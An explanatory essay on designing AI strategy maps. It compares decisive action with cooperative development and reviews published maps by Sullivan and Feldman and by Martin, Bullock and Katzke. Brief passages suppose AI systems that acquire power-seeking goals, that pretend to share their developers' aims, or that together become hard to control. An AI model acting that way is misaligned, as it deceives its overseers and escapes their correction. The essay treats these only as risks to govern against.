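# How many variables should a map of AI strategy have?

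## What a strategy map is and which variables it can hold

A strategy map for advanced AI is a table or diagram that lists a recommended course of action for each combination of uncertain conditions. These conditions include how far ahead the leading developer will be when AI systems outperform people at most work, and how hard it will be to make those systems do what their developers intend. Researchers in AI governance, who study how laws, institutions and companies should steer the technology, draw such maps because they do not trust any forecast enough to plan for a single future.

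Corin Katzke makes that case for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. Katzke points to a large survey of AI experts whose answers differed widely and changed with the wording of the questions, and to a 2019 forecasting tournament in which the crowd on Metaculus, a prediction site, narrowly beat chance on questions about AI. Another analysis, of different questions, reached a more favourable conclusion about the forecasters, but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. If nobody can tell which future is coming, it still helps to know which action would suit each one.

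### The parts of a map

A map maker starts with variables, the uncertain features of the world that seem to matter, and divides each into states. Some variables are continuous, so the map maker has to choose where to divide them. In one of Katzke's examples, the economist Anton Korinek divided the time left until human-level AI into three states: business as usual, about twenty years, and about five. A cell combines one state from each variable. The map maker then needs a list of options, the actions open to the decision-maker, and a ranking of outcomes to judge which options are better in each cell.

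The ranking of outcomes is easy to forget, but *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares three broad strategies, states its own. Its first priority is to avoid human extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing. Its second is to avoid a permanent authoritarian order, even one most people would find bearable, and its third is to avoid permanently entrenching any set of values, even good ones. Keeping room for further moral and political progress comes last. Two people who agree on the state of every variable could still fill in a cell differently if one fears a lasting autocracy about as much as extinction and the other does not.

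Here is an invented map with two variables, each with two states. The leading developer is either a month or a year ahead of its nearest rival, and advanced AI makes either attack or protection easier. The leader can act alone or negotiate, and the ranking puts avoiding catastrophe first.

| | Attack is easier | Protection is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader a year ahead** | Act alone | Negotiate |
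| **Leader a month ahead** | Negotiate | Negotiate |

The case for "act alone" is that a year may be long enough to accomplish something, and that rivals with the same technology would be dangerous. The case is weaker if either condition fails. The advice therefore depends on the combination of states, and anyone who considered the two variables separately would miss it. In Katzke's hypothetical example of this, someone might prefer human-level AI in twenty years to human-level AI in five, and easy alignment to hard, yet want the earlier date if alignment turns out to be easy, because the technology would then probably do more good than harm.

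### Decisive action and a cooperative process

The main debate is over how to end the period of danger, when somebody could still build or misuse an AI system with catastrophic results. The choice is between decisive action, in which the leader uses its advantage to end this period by itself, and a cooperative process, in which many parties end it together through institutions and agreements.

A later post by Convergence Analysis describes a precedent. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that it use this temporary superiority to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else, fighting one or two brief wars if necessary, and then establish a new League of Nations under American leadership. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for a federal world government, which he hoped the Soviet bloc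 would eventually join. Both wanted international control of the bomb, but they disagreed about whether one country should impose it while it could.

Most proposals about AI are less stark than Russell's. On the cooperative side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal prohibitions and compliance checks to stop research towards AI far beyond human ability. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One contributor, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the scenario's linchpin. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, emphasizes keeping a lead, but its position falls far short of an ultimatum.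 It argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and should not squander their advantage in computing power, so that they can shape the rules and norms for the technology.

A choice between two options is a simplification. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, distinguishes nine high-level views of how the world might come through the development of AI safely. They differ in how involved governments are and how centralised development becomes. The two-way choice is still worth keeping because advice differs most sharply there and a wrong answer would be hard to undo.

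### The three usual variables

Maps of this choice often use lead size, takeoff speed and the offence–defence balance.

Lead size is how far the leading AI developer or country is ahead of the next, and analysts usually measure it in months. A long lead favours decisive action, because the leader has time to make its systems safe and put them to use before a rival catches up.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff tends to favour decisive action, because it leaves little time for negotiating agreements and building institutions.

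The offence–defence balance is whether advanced AI makes attacking or defending easier. When attacking is easier, each additional party with powerful AI adds to the danger, and the case for one actor stopping the others gets stronger.

Lead size and takeoff speed also interact. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles once a year. A developer with a six-month lead then has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's by that measure. If the measure doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A map with lead size but no takeoff speed would put both situations in the same cell.

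Even familiar variables can have more than one meaning. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes takeoff speed in two ways: the time from AI that cannot automate much of the economy to AI that can automate all of it, and the time from below human ability to superintelligence. If laboratories reached superintelligence in a year but firms took ten years to adopt it, takeoff would be slow in the first sense and fast in the second.

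### Four candidates for inclusion

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Opinions on this vary widely. At the easy end of the scale in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, current techniques keep working all the way to superintelligence. At the hard end, any system trained by deep learning, the method behind today's models, acquires power-seeking goals once it is capable enough, whatever precautions its developers take.

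Actor count is the number of developers or states at or near the frontier of AI. Hua and Belfield, in a study of European competition law that Katzke reviews, count the corporations or states with comparable capabilities. Separately from the count, they consider whether those actors are private or public and whether they compete or cooperate. That seems right, because three developers that share safety research pose a different problem from three that spy on each other.

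Verification is the ability of parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The reward for cheating is also large, since a party that keeps training while the others pause could take the lead. Scher and colleagues concede in the 2025 preprint of their proposed agreement that verification might leak sensitive information. "Possible" and "impossible" may therefore be too crude a pair of states, because verification could be possible only on terms that governments refuse.

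Diffusion is how quickly a new AI capability spreads from its first developer to others. Kilian and colleagues instead use the word for how widely AI systems are distributed at the time of their development. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because each new owner needed the resources of a state. Training a frontier AI model is also expensive, but a developer with a year's lead could lose much of it in a week because, as Convergence Analysis points out, the developer can release a finished model or a thief can copy it.

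That last case shows how much the variables overlap, since fast diffusion both shortens the lead and raises the actor count. Similarly, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that harder alignment generally tilts the balance towards offence, because reliable defensive AI becomes harder to build and misaligned systems become a bigger threat. A map that leaves out one variable may therefore still include part of it through another.

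### Strategic parameters

The researcher Matthijs Maas uses the general term "strategic parameters" for what a map maker is looking for. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, he defines them as features of the world which "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI governance challenge". The definition adds that they determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. This test is fairly demanding, because a feature could make the future much better or worse and still fail it if the best course of action were the same either way.

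Maas sorts the parameters into three types: technical parameters, such as how fast the technology develops and how feasible it is to align; deployment parameters, which concern who develops it; and governance parameters, which concern which instruments of governance would work. Of the seven variables, takeoff speed and the offence–defence balance are technical, lead size is a deployment parameter, and verification is the only governance parameter. Because verification is one of the candidates, the usual three variables include no direct measure of whether cooperation would work, even though they are used to choose between cooperating and acting alone.

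Katzke uses Maas's term in scenario planning, a group of methods for testing strategies against several plausible futures. A scenario is a combination of parameters set to particular values, the same thing as a cell. Katzke adds that the right set of parameters depends on the scope and methods of the research, and that some parameters are more fixed than others. How fixed a parameter is may also depend on the actor. A small company has to accept the current state of verification, but a government can pay for better inspection technology, so verification is partly one of the government's options.

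Lead size, and with it the time available for safety work, is also both an input to the choice of plan and partly a result of it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches plans to the time available. A leading company relying on its own lead has two to nine months. That rises to one to three years if the US government secures the time, and to about ten years under strong international cooperation.

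### The case for a short map and the case for a long one

People who want a map to include every variable that could matter worry that leaving some out will produce wrong advice. In the invented map above, the advice for a leader with a year's advantage in a world where attack is easier is to act alone. Adding alignment difficulty splits that cell in two. If alignment is hard, the leader would be acting through systems it cannot rely on, and the advice may well reverse, which a reader of the smaller map would not learn.

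The argument for keeping a map to few variables is that a map with many may never become usable. Each new variable multiplies the number of cells, and Katzke puts the upper limit for reasoning through them by hand at around four to six variables. The seven in this debate exceed that limit. Somebody has to make a judgement for each cell, somebody else has to be able to check it, and the user has to work out which state each variable is in. If the map maker fills in hundreds of cells by guesswork, the error that worried the other side remains, spread over a larger table where it is harder to find.

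Both worries are sound, but neither settles how many variables a map should have. Leaving out a variable does harm only if including it would change the recommended option in cells that might occur. Extra variables are harmless unless they add work or guesswork out of proportion to the advice they correct. Which harm is greater depends a good deal on what the map is for.

### What a map may be for

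One use of a strategy map is choosing what to do now. A legislator or funder has to act before anyone knows the states, so besides a recommendation for each cell, they need either some idea of which cells are likely or an action that does acceptably well in most of them. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of their nine views, so someone deciding whether to fund it hardly needs a map. But increasing the American lead over China looks less valuable under the views that try to preserve an international balance of power, so a decision-maker considering it does have to take a position on the underlying uncertainties.

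A map can also help people plan for later choices that depend on what has happened by then. Convergence Analysis argues that a sound plan for lasting safety from AI is likely to be a set of conditionals, with a different goal and strategy for each scenario. A map for this purpose can be longer than one for choosing now, because its user doesn't have to guess today which scenario will occur. But somebody must be able to observe the state of each variable in time to act on it. Lead size might be observable in time, at least roughly. Alignment difficulty could matter enormously to the outcome but be of little use as a trigger for action, because a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims can look just like one that does.

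The third use is locating disagreement. *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas, 2022) sets out fifteen perspectives and explores the assumptions about the strategic parameters behind each one. Delaney and colleagues trace policy disagreements to cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion, such as how fast AI will progress. A long list of variables does less harm here than in the other uses, because nobody has to fill in every cell. Two people who disagree about a treaty can go down the list until they find an entry they answer differently.

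## Two small maps and the advice they give

A long list of variables can help people find where they disagree, but a government that has to choose a strategy needs a map that helps it decide. Two published maps, each with three variables or fewer, are meant to do this.

### Three questions and eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman build a map for American policymakers. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman used to build AI systems in the US government. They ask three questions, each with two answers:

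- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, which far outpaces humans and improves itself? Or will it stay "bounded and jagged", strong in some fields, weak in others, and up against limits for at least a while?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using existing AI and planning to imitate American advances later?

The answers combine into eight cells, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds. The question about copying concerns diffusion, but they use that word to mean the adoption of a country's AI systems abroad, which they treat mainly as a policy goal. They rank outcomes from a national standpoint, and success means stronger American security, broad prosperity, and democratic values at home and among allies, with the risks of AI managed responsibly.

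The table gives their advice on three policies. "Not stated" means that they offer no specific advice on that policy in that world.

| World | Export controls on chips | Emergency mobilisation | Spreading American systems abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing** | Tighten as far as enforcement allows | Consider it | Not stated |
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing** | Not stated | Probably unnecessary | Selectively, to allies and partners |
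| **Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing** | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time | Race defensively, but a single national project adds little | The main contest if China has its own chips |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing** | Not stated | Holding back is more attractive, but risky | Quickly, before China fills the gap |
| **Bounded AI, hard to copy, China racing** | Keep, without hindering deployment abroad | Invest, but below emergency levels | Quickly and aggressively |
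| **Bounded AI, hard to copy, China not racing** | Not stated | Not stated | Put safety ahead of speed |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy, China racing** | Little benefit, possibly harmful | Innovate at least as fast as China | A core part of foreign policy |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy, China not racing** | Not stated | Weaker case for public spending | The main contest |

Emergency mobilisation depends on all three answers. Sullivan and Feldman envisage a second Manhattan Project, with public money, close coordination between government and industry, and military secrecy. They think Washington might have to consider it only in World One, the first in the table. If China isn't racing, the United States can approach superintelligence at a more measured pace. If copying is easy, rivals will soon have whatever a national project builds. If AI stays bounded, the stakes don't justify emergency spending.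 Great confidence in two of the three conditions is therefore not enough to justify mobilisation.

The advice on export controls varies mainly with how easy copying is. But it covers only four worlds, all with a racing China, so a reader can't tell whether the controls should stay if China holds back. In the world with superintelligence, easy copying and a racing China, the advice also depends on a fourth variable, the reason copying is easy. American controls achieve almost nothing if China has developed its own chips and the technology around them, but they still gain time if the cause is theft or distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one.

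The evidence on copying shows why a single yes-or-no answer is awkward. In a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said American AI companies see distillation as a big problem because it lets Chinese companies come fairly close to a new model soon after its release. He called easy catching-up a "totally credible scenario". In an early 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he stressed that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. Both can be true because, as Sullivan and Feldman point out, a finished model may be easy to copy while the hardware behind it is not. Anyone using their map has to decide whether catching up means copying the model or matching the hardware.

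Spreading American systems abroad matters most where AI stays bounded, because wide use then brings more advantage than a slightly better model. If copying is hard and China isn't racing, the United States has time to make sure the systems it exports are safe. In the other three bounded worlds, speed matters more. If copying is easy and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would have the Development Finance Corporation, a US agency that funds projects overseas, help build data centres and networks around the world. They would even consider giving away or widely licensing safe versions of important systems.

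Their map offers much less advice on the choice between decisive action and a cooperative process. They write that if the United States reaches superintelligence first in World One, it will have to decide whether to stop others from getting there, but they don't say what it should decide. They expect an agreement with China to limit development to be fragile in World One because of mistrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. They think such a deal might be more viable where copying is easy, since both governments would fear that rogue states and other dangerous groups would get the technology. Sullivan told PBS that counting missiles and warheads is much easier than determining what an AI system can do. Verification affects his view of what is possible, but the map has no variable for it, so it can't show how the advice would change if inspection improved.

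### Choosing a policy without knowing the world

Sullivan and Feldman don't expect policymakers to know which world they are in. They recommend taking the world that seems most likely as a base case and asking whether each major policy makes sense there. Policymakers should then look at the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, and work out how to prevent or soften the worst outcomes, even if those worlds seem unlikely. The last step is to hedge by sorting policies into those that work in several worlds, those the government can reverse, and those that would do damage if the base case were wrong.

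If the base case is bounded AI, easy copying and a racing China, for example, export controls look nearly worthless, and dropping them might help American companies sell abroad. In World One, though, the controls would be among the most important policies available, and dropping them would be hard to reverse because chips already in Chinese data centres would stay there. Hedging therefore favours keeping the controls, provided that they do little harm in the base case. Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities and no rule for weighing the likely world against the dangerous one, so two officials could follow their procedure faithfully and disagree about how much harm is acceptable.

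Under the procedure, the government should still have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds after the choice, and the National Security Council should test policies against all of them. Intelligence agencies should watch the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others reproduce new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment, and revise the odds of each world accordingly. A small map has an advantage here because a government could conceivably keep eight plans up to date and assign people to watch three kinds of signal.

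Hedging can also make a variable unnecessary. Experts disagree about whether today's language models will lead to capable robots or whether that will take "world models", which represent the physical environment. Sullivan told PBS that he couldn't settle the dispute and that the United States should invest in both. A country that can afford both doesn't have to choose between them, so its map doesn't need another variable, which would double the number of worlds from eight to sixteen.

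Sullivan's experience shows how an assumption can go unnoticed. In 2022 he organised a White House exercise on how an AI race with China might develop and how the government would respond. He told The Verge that every scenario assumed the United States would keep its export controls. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its most powerful chips, to China, and Sullivan conceded that leaving out that possibility may have been "a failure of imagination on my part". The 2026 article allows for American policy to make catching up easier or harder, but it has no axis for whether the next administration will keep to the plan. This omission matters because the article's procedure relies on years of monitoring and eight sets of plans.

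Sullivan and Feldman concede that reality is more complicated than their diagram. The diagram could have more than three axes, each axis could be a spectrum, and it would need to change if another country became a serious competitor. They also describe a likely revision for when superintelligence is clearly within reach. Bounded AI would no longer be a possibility, and a new axis might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. The map would still have eight worlds, because one axis would replace another.

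That swap may come too late. Four of the existing worlds already contain superintelligence, and the advice for them today depends partly on whether it would be dangerous. A government that waits until superintelligence is within reach to consider the danger may have spent years on a mobilisation that made sense only if superintelligence could be controlled. The proposed axis is also partly an outcome, because whether superintelligence is beneficial depends on what its developers do. Alignment difficulty would be a more useful variable because it describes the problem developers face before they act.

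### Three strategies on a heat map

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke (December 2024), uses two variables: alignment difficulty and timelines. Timelines are the number of years until transformative AI, which they define as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

They compare three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who use their lead to spread protective technologies such as better cyberdefence before dangerous AI becomes common. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development, races ahead and uses its dominant position to keep others from causing a catastrophe. Under a Global Moratorium, international control of computing power stops frontier development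 above a certain level of capability until it is safe to continue. Strategic Advantage is a form of decisive action, and the other two are versions of a cooperative process.

Timelines under five years count as short, five to twenty as medium, and more than twenty as long. Alignment difficulty runs from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods, including those that reward a model for answers people prefer, are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require techniques that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal states to detect deception. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. These divisions are somewhat loose, and *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* elsewhere counts level 4 as easy.

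The map itself is a heat map, a chart that uses colour to show which strategy is preferable at each combination of difficulty and timeline. With the cut-offs above, it reduces to roughly this:

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if timelines are extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
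| **Moderate alignment** | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight; Strategic Advantage gains ground at levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative Development |
| **Hard alignment** | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, at least below ten years | Cooperative Development |

Cooperative Development does badly on very short timelines because the incentives to race or break an agreement are too strong. If alignment is easy, the main danger on short timelines is misuse, which a single dominant power could limit. Martin, Bullock and Katzke warn against starting a project to gain that dominance when timelines are long, because it would speed up AI and intensify rivalry without securing the advantage any sooner. At difficulty levels 5 and 6, the case for such a project extends to longer timelines, since ordinary regulation may fail to make several companies careful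 enough. If alignment is nearly impossible, they call further progress a "suicide race", in which it makes no difference who wins. With more than twenty years available, researchers might find a safer kind of AI, so Cooperative Development is the better strategy at every level of difficulty.

A user's place on this map changes just because time passes. In December 2024, someone who expected transformative AI at the end of 2030 was six years away from it, which put them in the medium band. In December 2026, the same forecast puts them four years away, in the short band. If alignment is easy, that move changes the preferred strategy from Cooperative Development to Strategic Advantage.

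The heat map omits takeoff speed and the offence–defence balance because they tend to correlate with its two variables, alignment difficulty and timelines. Longer timelines generally imply a slower takeoff, since AI would make the same progress over more years. Shorter timelines favour attackers, because an attacker needs only a mature technology, while defence often requires a whole society to adopt new protections. Harder alignment also favours attackers.

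But a guess may not be good enough. Martin, Bullock and Katzke argue that Strategic Advantage is more viable when the advantage of offence is temporary or limited to whoever gets there first, and that a moratorium becomes more attractive if attackers are likely to keep their advantage. That difference might decide between the two strategies in the cell for moderate alignment and short timelines, where they compete. They also raise questions that they leave off the chart, including how fast AI technology will spread, whether regulators would write rules that address the main risks, and how likely a visible warning is before a catastrophe.

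### Equal feasibility and an indifferent reader

For the heat map, Martin, Bullock and Katzke assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle. They judge a moratorium the least feasible and Cooperative Development the most, because governments were already setting up AI safety institutes and reporting requirements, but this ranking doesn't affect the heat map. They also assume that good-faith engagement with China is possible, that countries could coordinate to slow AI down, particularly after strong evidence of danger, and that regulators could require effective safety tests.

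These assumptions matter most for the moratorium, which needs effective verification. Martin, Bullock and Katzke warn that a failed moratorium may be much worse than no attempt. If the most cautious developers slow down and the others don't, the cautious ones lose the lead that both of the other strategies rely on. So if inspectors can't verify compliance, a different strategy may be better than a weaker moratorium in the cells marked "Global Moratorium".

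Readers who commented on the analysis disagreed about this. One argued that better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers, so stopping large training runs would gain a year or two at best. Another expected controlling AI chips to be the same kind of problem as controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Someone replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets past the authorities, and that mostly effective enforcement isn't good enough if one failure could kill most of humanity. Neither variable of the heat map bears directly on that dispute.

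The other assumption is that the reader is roughly indifferent among the three strategies before considering difficulty and timelines. Martin, Bullock and Katzke call this unrealistic and say they adopt it to isolate the effect of the two variables. Someone who strongly opposes Strategic Advantage because it might start a war should still oppose it somewhat less when alignment is easier and timelines are shorter.

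The heat map therefore shows which way a preference should move, and it gives a final recommendation only to an indifferent reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy alignment and short timelines together add two points to Strategic Advantage relative to Cooperative Development. A reader who was indifferent should now prefer Strategic Advantage. But a reader who rated it five points lower because of the risk of war should still prefer Cooperative Development by three points, and might not prefer Strategic Advantage in any cell. Martin, Bullock and Katzke aren't indifferent either. They regard Cooperative Development as the default, assuming it can work, because it has the fewest intrinsic risks.

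### The cost of being in another cell

The heat map favours Cooperative Development when alignment is easy and timelines are longer, but one commenter objected that nobody knows whether alignment is easy. The commenter argued that if there is even a modest chance that it is hard, a moratorium may be better, because misalignment would be much worse than a delay. The commenter made an exception for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of preventing safe AI forever.

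To illustrate the objection, suppose Cooperative Development leads to no loss if alignment is easy and a loss of 100 units if it is hard, while a successful moratorium leads to a loss of 5 units either way because it delays the benefits of AI. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that alignment is easy would look up the "easy" row and choose Cooperative Development. But its expected loss is 10 per cent of 100, or 10 units, twice that of the moratorium. Cooperative Development is the better choice only if the chance of hard alignment is below 5 per cent.

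The reply from the analysis's side conceded that the preferences in the heat map show what is best only if difficulty and timelines are known with certainty. It also conceded that a model with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more heavily, especially if it put significant weight on short timelines or hard alignment. But the reply argued that an attempted moratorium can fail, and that a half-successful one is the worst result if alignment is feasible, because the developers who might have built defences have given up their chance to do so.

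Suppose a moratorium can fail, and that failure causes a loss of 100 units if alignment is hard and 30 if it is easy, because reckless developers take the lead. With a 10 per cent chance of hard alignment, the expected loss from failure is 37 units. An attempt that is equally likely to succeed or fail then has an expected loss of 21 units, compared with 10 for Cooperative Development. The moratorium is the better choice only if its chance of failure is below about 16 per cent. On these numbers, the choice depends on whether a moratorium is feasible, and the heat map assumes that it is.

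Both the objection and the reply seem largely right. The objection shows that following the advice in the most likely cell can be a mistake even when every entry in the table is correct, and the reply shows that the most cautious strategy isn't always the remedy. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* helps somewhat with uncertainty by considering how easily a country could change course. A country could move from Cooperative Development to either of the other strategies. It would struggle to return to cooperation from Strategic Advantage, because it would already have damaged trust and intensified the race. It could move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but if chips had kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very fast once the restrictions ended. This favours starting with Cooperative Development, much as Sullivan and Feldman favour policies that a government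 can reverse, though being able to switch helps only if the warning comes in time.

### What each map would miss

The two maps overlap a little, since a plateau in AI progress amounts to a longer timeline. Otherwise their variables differ, and each map has a cell whose advice would probably change if the other map's variables were added.

That cell is Sullivan and Feldman's World One. They take the loss of human control seriously there and suggest a restraint agreement with China, but also suggest considering a second Manhattan Project. Martin, Bullock and Katzke would want a moratorium if alignment is hard, but Sullivan and Feldman's map has no point at which restraint should replace the race. The omission matters less where AI stays bounded, because loss of control is then a smaller danger.

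Martin, Bullock and Katzke favour Strategic Advantage when alignment is easy and timelines are short. But if copying is easy, rivals will quickly reproduce whatever the central project builds, and the advantage won't last. If copying is hard and China isn't racing, the United States could keep its lead without an emergency programme. The two maps therefore agree on a concentrated national effort only if copying is hard and China is racing. Martin, Bullock and Katzke do consider diffusion. They treat the fast diffusion of dangerous capabilities as a reason to centralise development, but they also say that easy catching-up may prevent any state from gaining a strong advantage, in which case ordinary deterrence might keep the peace.

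Combining the maps would take more than adding variables, because they also compare different kinds of options. Sullivan and Feldman advise on separate policies, which a government can adjust one at a time, while Martin, Bullock and Katzke compare whole strategies. Both Strategic Advantage and a Global Moratorium include controls on chip sales, for instance, although a moratorium would apply them worldwide. An official deciding only whether to restrict sales to China may not need to know which strategy is better. If Sullivan and Feldman added alignment difficulty to their map, it would change little about their advice for World One unless they also treated stopping as a full alternative to racing.

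## How combinations multiply and how impossible ones are removed

The number of cells in a map is the product of the numbers of states its variables can take. Three variables with two states each make 8 cells, as in Sullivan and Feldman's map, and seven make 128. Two states are often too few, though, and seven variables with three states each make 2,187 cells.

The map maker also has to rate three strategies in each of the 2,187 cells, which takes 6,561 judgments. At five minutes each, that is about 547 hours, or nearly fourteen weeks of full-time work, not counting review by others.

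Much of this effort would be pointless, because many cells describe worlds that could hardly exist. A developer can't stay a year ahead, for example, if its rivals reproduce every new capability within a week.

### Judging pairs instead of cells

General morphological analysis is a method for listing every combination of states and then removing the impossible ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded it and worked by hand. Tom Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, has developed it using software since the 1990s.

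The removal step is called cross-consistency assessment. If two states can't coexist, no cell that contains both of them is possible, so analysts can judge pairs of states and leave the whole cells to a computer. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Analysts take two variables and ask whether either directly restricts the other. If not, they leave all the pairs of states in place and move on.
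2. If so, they go through the pairs of states one by one and mark each as possible, borderline or impossible.
3. They write down the reason for any mark that isn't obvious, because others will challenge it.
4. Software removes every cell that contains an impossible pair.

Seven variables form 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). With three states each, every pair of variables has nine pairs of states, which makes 189 judgments. At five minutes each, they take less than sixteen hours. Judging pairs instead of whole cells saves more time on larger maps. Nine variables with four states each, for example, make 262,144 cells but only 576 pairs of states.

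A pair can be impossible as a matter of logic or of fact. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building them only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. In a Japanese study of disasters, preventing earthquakes was impossible because nobody yet knows how. Ritchey also allows analysts to exclude pairs on normative grounds, as when Swedish fire chiefs ruled out supplying expensive equipment without the training to use it. Normative exclusions make sense when the variables are choices, but most variables in a strategy map describe the world, and undesirable situations can still happen. If an analyst removed every cell with hard alignment and an arms race because nobody should let that happen, the map would lack the advice people need in that situation.

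The word "directly" in the first step matters too. Suppose fast diffusion raises the actor count, and a high actor count makes verification impractical. An analyst who therefore ruled out verification under fast diffusion would miss the possibility that controls on chips keep the number of developers small, in which case inspectors might still be able to do their job. Ritchey warns that beginners often make this mistake by looking for incompatibilities between every pair of variables.

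AI may reduce the work of judging pairs. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a single AI system simulates a panel of experts on Germany's energy transition. It scores how strongly each state of one variable supports or hinders each state of another. Because the influence can differ in each direction, seven three-state variables would need 378 scores instead of 189. An AI system can easily produce that many, but the experts it simulates may all share the same blind spots.

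### How many cells survive

Each cell in the seven-variable map contains 21 pairs of states, and it survives only if all 21 are possible. Suppose that 10 per cent of pairs are impossible, independently of one another. The chance that a cell survives is then 0.9²¹, or about 11 per cent, which leaves about 239 of the 2,187 cells. About 745 cells survive if 5 per cent of pairs are impossible, and about 20 survive if 20 per cent are.

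The size of the map therefore depends heavily on how strict the analysts are about which pairs are possible. If they rule out 20 per cent of pairs instead of 10, the map shrinks from one that would fill a small book to one that fits on a page.

Ritchey reports that between 1 and 10 per cent of cells usually survive, which is close to the range between these two examples. But he adds that models of the long-term future often keep many more, because it is hard to rule out distant developments with confidence. A map of AI strategy probably belongs in that group. If its maker gets down to 20 cells, they may have ruled out some combinations with more confidence than the evidence allows.

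It is also unrealistic to assume that exclusions are independent. When variables run from low to high, impossible pairs tend to combine opposite extremes. If five of the seven variables move together, so that none of them can be low while another is high, this excludes two pairs of states for each of ten pairs of variables, or 20 of the 189 pairs of states. The formula for independent exclusions predicts about 209 surviving cells, but 567 survive because the exclusions overlap. For example, a cell with two variables low and two high contains four impossible pairs, but the software can remove it only once.

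### When an unlikely pair is deleted

Any pair of states appears in 243 of the 2,187 cells, because the other five variables can take any of their states. Wrongly marking one pair as impossible therefore removes a ninth of the map.

These small risks also add up. If an analyst deletes 10 per cent of 189 pairs, or about 19, and each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that the real world lies in the deleted part of the map could be as high as 19 per cent. The analyst could defend each deletion separately and still produce a map with a serious chance of leaving its user without advice.

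Deleting cells does little harm if they would have received the same recommendation as those nearby, because a user who ends up there can follow the same advice. If they would have received the opposite recommendation, the deletion is harmful even when the pair is unlikely, particularly if a wrong choice would be catastrophic. The borderline mark helps because it keeps doubtful cells on the map but flags them as suspect. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also advises analysts to stay open to strange combinations that seem impossible at first.

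### Fifteen million futures and four scenarios

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied a variation of the method to AI. Its 14 variables include takeoff speed, timelines, race dynamics, the type of developer, how widely AI systems are distributed and the strength of international governance. Each variable has three or four states, which makes 15,116,544 cells.

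They surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums, asking them to rate the states one at a time. They received 79 surveys on each state's likelihood and 42 on its impact. Many experts found impact harder to judge because it required so much speculation. In the discussion of *AI Alternative Futures*, a post recruiting participants, its author admitted that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

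The researchers then paired the states and gave each pair the average of its two likelihood ratings. For example, human-level general AI was rated 0.51 and a takeoff driven by competition was rated 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120 left. But the 47 states they count can form only 1,081 different pairs, so the total must include repeats or states paired with themselves. This makes it hard to tell how much the consistency check achieved.

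An algorithm called k-means then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The analyst tells k-means how many groups to make, so the choice of four came from the researchers and not from the data. From the groups they assembled four scenarios:

- *Balancing Act*: slow progress and widely available AI, with countries turning inward.
- *Accelerating Change*: a faster, competitive transition dominated by large technology companies.
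- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: many limited AI systems that together become hard to control.
- *Emergence*: a fast takeoff in a centralised programme during an arms race.

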